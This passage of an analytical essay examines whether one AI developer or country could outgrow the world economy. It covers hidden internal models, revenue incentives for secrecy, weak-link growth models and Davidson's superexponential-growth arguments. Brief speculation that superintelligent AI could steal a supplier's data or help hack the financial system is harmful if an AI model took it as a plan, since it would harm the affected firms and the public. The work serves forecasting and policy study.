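Rankings and lag estimates cover only models that outsiders can use, and a developer may have had a better model internally for months. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI staff could use six months before its release. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal model better than Mythos 5. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites sources who say that both companies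 have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's internal measurements of *log-perplexity*, which indicates how badly a model predicts the next token in a fixed sample of text, here OpenAI's own code. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, but improved greatly by GPT-6.2, and that the next internal model is better still.

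The measure leaves out everything developers do after the first stage of training, and that later work accounted for most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Other developers have not published comparable figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's internal model is ahead of its rivals' internal models.

A leader with a hidden model can be much further ahead than public models suggest. If open models are four months behind the public frontier and the leader's best model is six months ahead of it, the leader is ten months ahead of open models. That lead amounts to a factor of 5.7 with a four-month doubling time, and a factor of 1,024 with a one-month doubling time. In the earlier example, the leader's effective share of computing would rise from 15% to 24%.

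Rivals also hold back models. If every leading developer keeps its best model private for six months, the gaps between them stay the same, and only firms that rely on public models fall further behind. Hanson's argument depends on whether one developer holds back much more than the others, and the public evidence cannot settle that. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that unreleased frontier models are especially hard to assess.

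### Selling one model and keeping a better one

Premise 4 includes the claim that secrecy costs revenue. Yudkowsky illustrated the reasoning with Stephen King, who sells each novel to hundreds of thousands of readers and uses the proceeds to buy other people's books. King would gain very little by keeping a novel to himself.

An AI developer can sell one model and keep a better one for its own research. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and 20% expected a public release. One described a developer that never releases its large model but distils it into cheaper models for customers. The developer earns money from the cheaper models, and rivals cannot distil the large one.

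Suppose customers buy the best model on sale and rivals are four months behind the leader's best internal model. If the leader holds each model back for two months, its product is still two months ahead of its rivals' products. If it waits six months, its rivals will be selling better models, and it could lose most of its customers. The leader can therefore keep each model secret for almost four months and still sell the best one.

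Customers do seem to pay for the best models. Between May and September 2025, closed developers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to hundreds of them. By August 2026, eight of the ten most used models there by volume were open, so closed developers' share of revenue may have fallen.

A firm that sells a model just ahead of its rivals' still gives up revenue, because a much better model could earn much more. If revenue grows in proportion to the capability a firm sells, a firm whose product is one doubling behind its best model gives up half its potential revenue. At four doublings, it gives up 94%. Hanson's point about revenue is therefore much stronger against a project that must keep buying chips for years to gain a very large lead than against a takeoff over weeks. At Anthropic's August revenue rate, a month without sales would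 cost about $5.4 billion, which investors could cover.

Keeping a model private also helps the leader less than it may seem to, because a developer can use a model for research and sell it at the same time. Secrecy helps only by slowing rivals down or by freeing the chips that customers would have used. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) nevertheless finds that firms have strong incentives to keep their most capable systems for internal work, since automating scarce expertise can give them a decisive advantage. The interviewed researchers also saw pressures against secrecy, including the need for income, staff who leak, and a culture of boasting about new capabilities.

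Safety is now another reason to hold models back. Mills reports a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Anthropic told her that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Safety concerns can also lead developers to share more. Pachocki acknowledged that his figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but published them because he wants developers to agree on common limits. Such an agreement would resemble the binding agreements on Yudkowsky's 2008 list, though so far OpenAI has only proposed it.

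## From faster AI research to outgrowing the world economy

A project that out-researched every other AI developer would have beaten only a small industry. Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2026 was about 0.06% of world output. To take over most industries, as Hanson's UberTool planned to, a project would have to turn better software into cheaper medicines, electricity and machines faster than everyone else can.

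### Research that waits for the physical world

AI developers can test many improvements on computers they already own, but most other industries have no equivalent. If a new drug takes two years to devise and eight to test, an AI that devises drugs instantly shortens the process only from ten years to eight. The AI might also pick better candidates, so that fewer fail, and it could propose a thousand at once. But each candidate still needs patients, and a trial that must follow them for two years can't finish sooner. New power stations and factories also take time to build, and engineers discover some design flaws only after construction.

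Chan and colleagues note that agriculture and drug development have needed more and more labour to progress at the same rate. Automated researchers could supply that labour, but they would help much less where the delay comes from waiting for a crop to grow or a patient to recover.

Gains in software can matter even if they only partly carry over to other fields. Davidson and colleagues model an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Together these loops can outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which is why automating only 5% of research outside software was enough for explosive growth in their simulation. But both loops depend on other businesses. A chip designer has to use the better software, and a customer has to earn enough from it to pay for the next round. Their result is therefore better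 evidence for a global takeoff than for a local one.

### Growth at the pace of the slowest input

In the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones that Clancy simplified, the tasks left to people can hold growth down, but growth could still explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti (2026) have since tried to quantify this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They call the tasks that slow everything else down "weak links".

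Their result depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, applied here to tasks across the whole economy. If σ is below 1, even an infinite supply of some tasks leaves total output finite. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Tasks AI does with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
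|---|---|---|---|
| Everything software now does (2% of the economy) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (one third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of everything | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 for their main estimates. On that assumption, unlimited free software would make the world less than 1% richer, and unlimited free cognitive work would make it about 19% richer. This calculation holds labour in the remaining jobs fixed. If the displaced office workers all moved into those jobs and doubled the labour there, while the stock of machines and buildings stayed the same, the gain at the same σ would be about 48% instead of 19%.

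Over longer periods, new ideas also let machines take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate this in two ways. In the first, machines keep improving about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American private business since 1950. Economic growth then reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, at 9.5 points a year. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If people must always do some essential tasks, growth eventually falls back towards the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Otherwise, income becomes infinite before 2060 in the simulation, though a real economy would reach physical limits first.

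In the historical work behind these simulations, Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines for the tasks already automated would have added little. But they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT when machines took over each task, a step they call heroic. If the true rate of automation were half their estimate, the gap between how fast machines and people improve in private business would shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They label the paper preliminary.

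Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement between the two groups largely to these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation should come earlier than Jones allows. By comparison, growth is 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios that the post discusses. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the economist William Nordhaus had already found that very fast growth depends mainly on how well information can replace conventional inputs.

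Models that divide work into tasks may be misleading. Trammell told Epoch AI about a researcher who had to email him an explanation and then discuss it with him on a call. An AI might have written the email faster, but she wrote it herself because she would otherwise have had to learn the AI's wording before the call, and automating the email alone would have saved her no time. Trammell concludes that the economic effects of AI could arrive later than task-based models predict, and then more suddenly. A sudden arrival would fit Yudkowsky's view better than it would fit Jones and Tonetti's smooth curves, if one project could do the whole job long before its rivals could.

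Weak links also affect who gets paid. In a competitive market with σ below 1, an input's share of income falls as the input becomes abundant. Suppose σ is 0.5 and one project supplies all the world's cognitive work, which earns a third of world income. If the project then supplies a hundred times as much at competitive prices, world output rises by 49%, but cognitive work's share of income falls from 33% to 0.5%. Most of the money goes to people who own factories or do the tasks that AI can't. A monopolist could avoid this by limiting supply and charging far more, so the project's income would depend on keeping out rivals with similar models.

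An advanced project could still do harm despite slow inputs. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, breaking one link can be very damaging. His example is someone using AI that is superhuman at software to hack the financial system. A project could do that long before it could produce much of the world's output.

### One country against the rest

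*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) makes the best-developed case that one party could outgrow everyone else. Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote the paper on explosive growth described above, mainly discusses countries in a world where AI can do nearly all human work, including physical work through robots. An economy could then invest its output in more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output to invest. Growth would become *superexponential*, meaning the growth rate itself would keep rising.

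Under ordinary exponential growth at the same rate, a country that starts eight times as large as another stays eight times as large. Under superexponential growth the larger one also grows faster, so its lead widens. The simplest version of this is

d*Y*/d*t* = *Y*²,

where *Y* is a party's size. Its growth rate equals its size, so a party twice as large grows twice as fast. The exponent of 2 is not as arbitrary as it looks. When Jones and Tonetti boil their faster simulation down to a single equation, they get an exponent of 2.06. Starting from size *Y*₀, the solution is

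*Y*(*t*) = 1/(1/*Y*₀ − *t*),

which becomes infinite when *t* = 1/*Y*₀. Let one party start at 0.6 and the other at 0.4, with no trade and no copying between them.

| Time | Larger party | Smaller party | Larger party's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 1.65 | 60 | 1.18 | 98% |
| 1.67 | no limit | 1.2 | 100% |

The larger party grows to infinity at *t* = 1.67, by which time the smaller one has only tripled. The smaller party grows throughout and would also have reached infinity, at *t* = 2.5.

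Davidson's first objection to his own argument is trade. If two countries trade extensively and learn from one another, they grow as a single unit. In the model, when both parties share everything, each grows at a rate equal to their combined size, so the ratio between them stays at 1.5. Both also grow faster than they would alone, and their combined size becomes infinite at *t* = 1. By sharing, the larger party reaches any given size sooner but gives up its chance of dominance.

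Trade also gives outsiders a way to defend themselves. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading and the other three-quarters stuck together, the others' output would explode at *t* = 1.33 in the model, by which time American output would have grown by only half. Davidson replies that a country with more than half of world output can refuse trade without falling behind, and that a leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from a quarter to a little over 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

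The same arithmetic applies to a project that starts with a thousandth of the world's capacity, closes itself off, and grows under the same law as everyone else. The rest of the world's capacity explodes at *t* = 1.001, by which time the project's has grown by only 0.1%. This illustrates Hanson's premise 4, that secrecy deprives a project of the outside improvements it needs. An eightfold rise in Anthropic's share of world output would take it only from 0.06% to about 0.5%.

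However, the right measure of a party's size depends on what feeds back into growth. If human researchers stop mattering much, size is better measured by a party's automated labour and the machines that labour can use. A project that owned most of the world's automated labour could be the larger party even if its income were small. The equation also assumes that everyone else has the same feedback. If rivals depended on human researchers, the project could start smaller and still overtake them, because only its growth would be accelerating.

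Hanson's argument also needs outsiders to learn from one another, because otherwise their combined size doesn't count. Suppose a project has 15% of the relevant capacity, roughly the effective share of computing calculated earlier for OpenAI, and ten rivals have 8.5% each. If the rivals share their discoveries with one another, they run away first. If all eleven keep their discoveries to themselves, the project runs away at *t* = 6.67, when each rival has reached only about 0.2.

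### How much has to leak

Complete secrecy and complete sharing are both unrealistic. An intermediate model sets each party's growth rate equal to its own size plus a fraction φ of the other's, so that φ measures spillover. The parties again start at 0.6 and 0.4, and we look at them when the larger has grown a thousandfold.

| Spillover, φ | Larger party's share after growing 1,000-fold |
|---|---|
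| 0 | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 64% |
| 1 | 60% |

With any φ below 1, the larger party would eventually win if growth continued without limit. But at 90% spillover, its share hardly changes during a thousandfold expansion, which is more growth than the world economy has seen since industrialization began. So Hanson's "nearly as much" in premise 3 is good enough at 90% spillover, but not at 50%.

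Davidson finds one objection the hardest to answer, which is that countries behind the frontier could copy the leader's technology. He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its own companies would work against that effort, because AI is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are abroad. For example, an American company could earn a lot by selling AI that tells workers in a German factory how to build robots, but the robots would then be in Germany.

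One of the people behind AI 2027 disputed this in the comments on Davidson's post, arguing that if the leading country develops technology a hundred times as fast as before, German engineers taking apart its products at human speed will understand each one only after it is obsolete. Davidson answered that the German engineers would have AI too, perhaps Chinese AI six months behind the best. He later conceded that during a very fast software takeoff, a six-month gap might be enough to make reverse engineering too slow. But he expects software gains to run out at some point, after which others would soon have AI about as good and, if building up industry takes many more years, time to catch up. The disagreement is thus mainly about whether rapid software gains will continue while industry is being built up.

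Self-sufficiency is also a problem, because no country makes every part of an advanced chip on its own. Davidson thinks a country with more than half of world output could still cut itself off. If decoupling reduced every country's output to a third, the leader's share would be unchanged, and with an economy that doubles every few weeks it would soon make up the loss. This assumes that decoupling hurts the leader no more than the others, but a country that is strong in software and imports its chips might be hurt much more.

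The leader's advantage could also be temporary, because if technology has a ceiling, the laggards eventually reach it too. Davidson suggests that a leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected that the American economy is about a thousand times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States still can't dictate to North Korea because it has nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this. He replied that a big enough economic lead would probably bring the technology to overcome a nuclear deterrent, but admitted that this was speculative.

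### One company against the rest

A single company is closer than a country to what Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about. Davidson thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the world, but that it is surprisingly plausible. A company is better coordinated than a country and has no domestic competitors selling its secrets, but it would start with little physical capital. Davidson puts the world's factories, buildings, machines and other productive capital at about $400 trillion. Even a company that spent $1 trillion would have only 0.25% of that.

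The company would therefore need machines that build more machines, and it would have to finish before rivals had AI as good as its own. If it had nine months, its $1 trillion of capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson originally estimated that capital would double about once a year just after AI matched human workers. At that rate, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months.

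Davidson later became more optimistic about the company's chances, because he thought its lead should be counted from when its AI has finished improving itself and is much better than human engineers. The scenario he then found most plausible has a lead of about six months, about $250 billion of capital and a doubling time that starts near one month and shortens. Without the shortening, $250 billion would become $16 trillion in six months, only 4% of the $400 trillion that everybody else has. To reach $400 trillion in that time, the capital would have to double every 17 days on average. Davidson said he would still bet against the company.

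The company would also need help from firms with expertise it lacks. The Dutch firm ASML makes machines that are essential to chip factories, and Davidson doubts that a company could quickly reproduce them. ASML could demand a large part of the gains, or wait six months and deal with one of the company's rivals. His critic thought that superintelligent AI could get around ASML by buying the firm, stealing its data or hiring away its staff.

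### Early humans, farmers and industrial Britain

Small groups have displaced much larger ones before. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted two million years of estimated world output with three modes of growth, each about a hundred times as fast as the one before: hunting, farming and industry. In his IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, he describes how the population grew from about 10,000 protohumans to 4 million people over the hunting era, doubling roughly every quarter of a million years. Then, about 10,000 years ago, a few of those 4 million began to farm, and their communities grew far faster.

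In *Outside View of Singularity*, a June 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that forecasters should look at how similar events turned out before imagining the details of the next one. In this record, early adopters gained in every transition, but by less each time. Humans replaced their closest relatives entirely, while Britain, which started the industrial revolution, gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. Hanson inferred that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

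He offered three explanations for the trend. The economy now doubles in fewer generations, so a first mover whose head start lasts a fixed fraction of the doubling time has fewer generations to multiply in. People share information better, so an innovation can spread without its inventors displacing anyone. And competitors who depend on one another are harder to displace, which is why the countries of Western Europe rose together.

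The first explanation could reverse with AI, and Hanson said that it was sensitive to generation times. With 25-year generations, the population of hunters doubled about once every 10,000 generations, while an economy that doubles every 15 years does so in less than one generation. An AI model can be copied much faster than a person can grow up. If the world economy doubled every month and copying took an hour, about 700 generations of copies would fit into each doubling, although the number of chips would limit how many copies could run.

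The other two explanations describe trends that a determined project could try to escape. A reader commented under the post that farming and industry were easy to copy by looking at them, whereas an AI's code can stay on its owner's server. Industry also spread very unevenly. Western Europe industrialized together, but much of the world did not follow for two centuries. Output per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today.

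Three or four transitions are also too few to establish a trend. They are more useful as evidence of which conditions let a small group displace others. Hanson's 1998 fit suggests that farming substituted for hunting, while industry complemented farming, which made the transition to industry smoother. Farmers had little need of hunters and took over their land, but industrial countries had factory workers to feed, so they bought food from farmers and sold them tools.

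By Jones and Tonetti's weak-links argument, industrialization is the closer precedent for AI as long as some essential tasks need people or other firms' machines. An AI project would then grow by trading, and its customers and suppliers would grow with it. Once AI and robots can do every task, the project no longer needs the people outside it, and early farming becomes the closer precedent. But it would still face other owners of AI and robots, who wouldn't need outsiders either.
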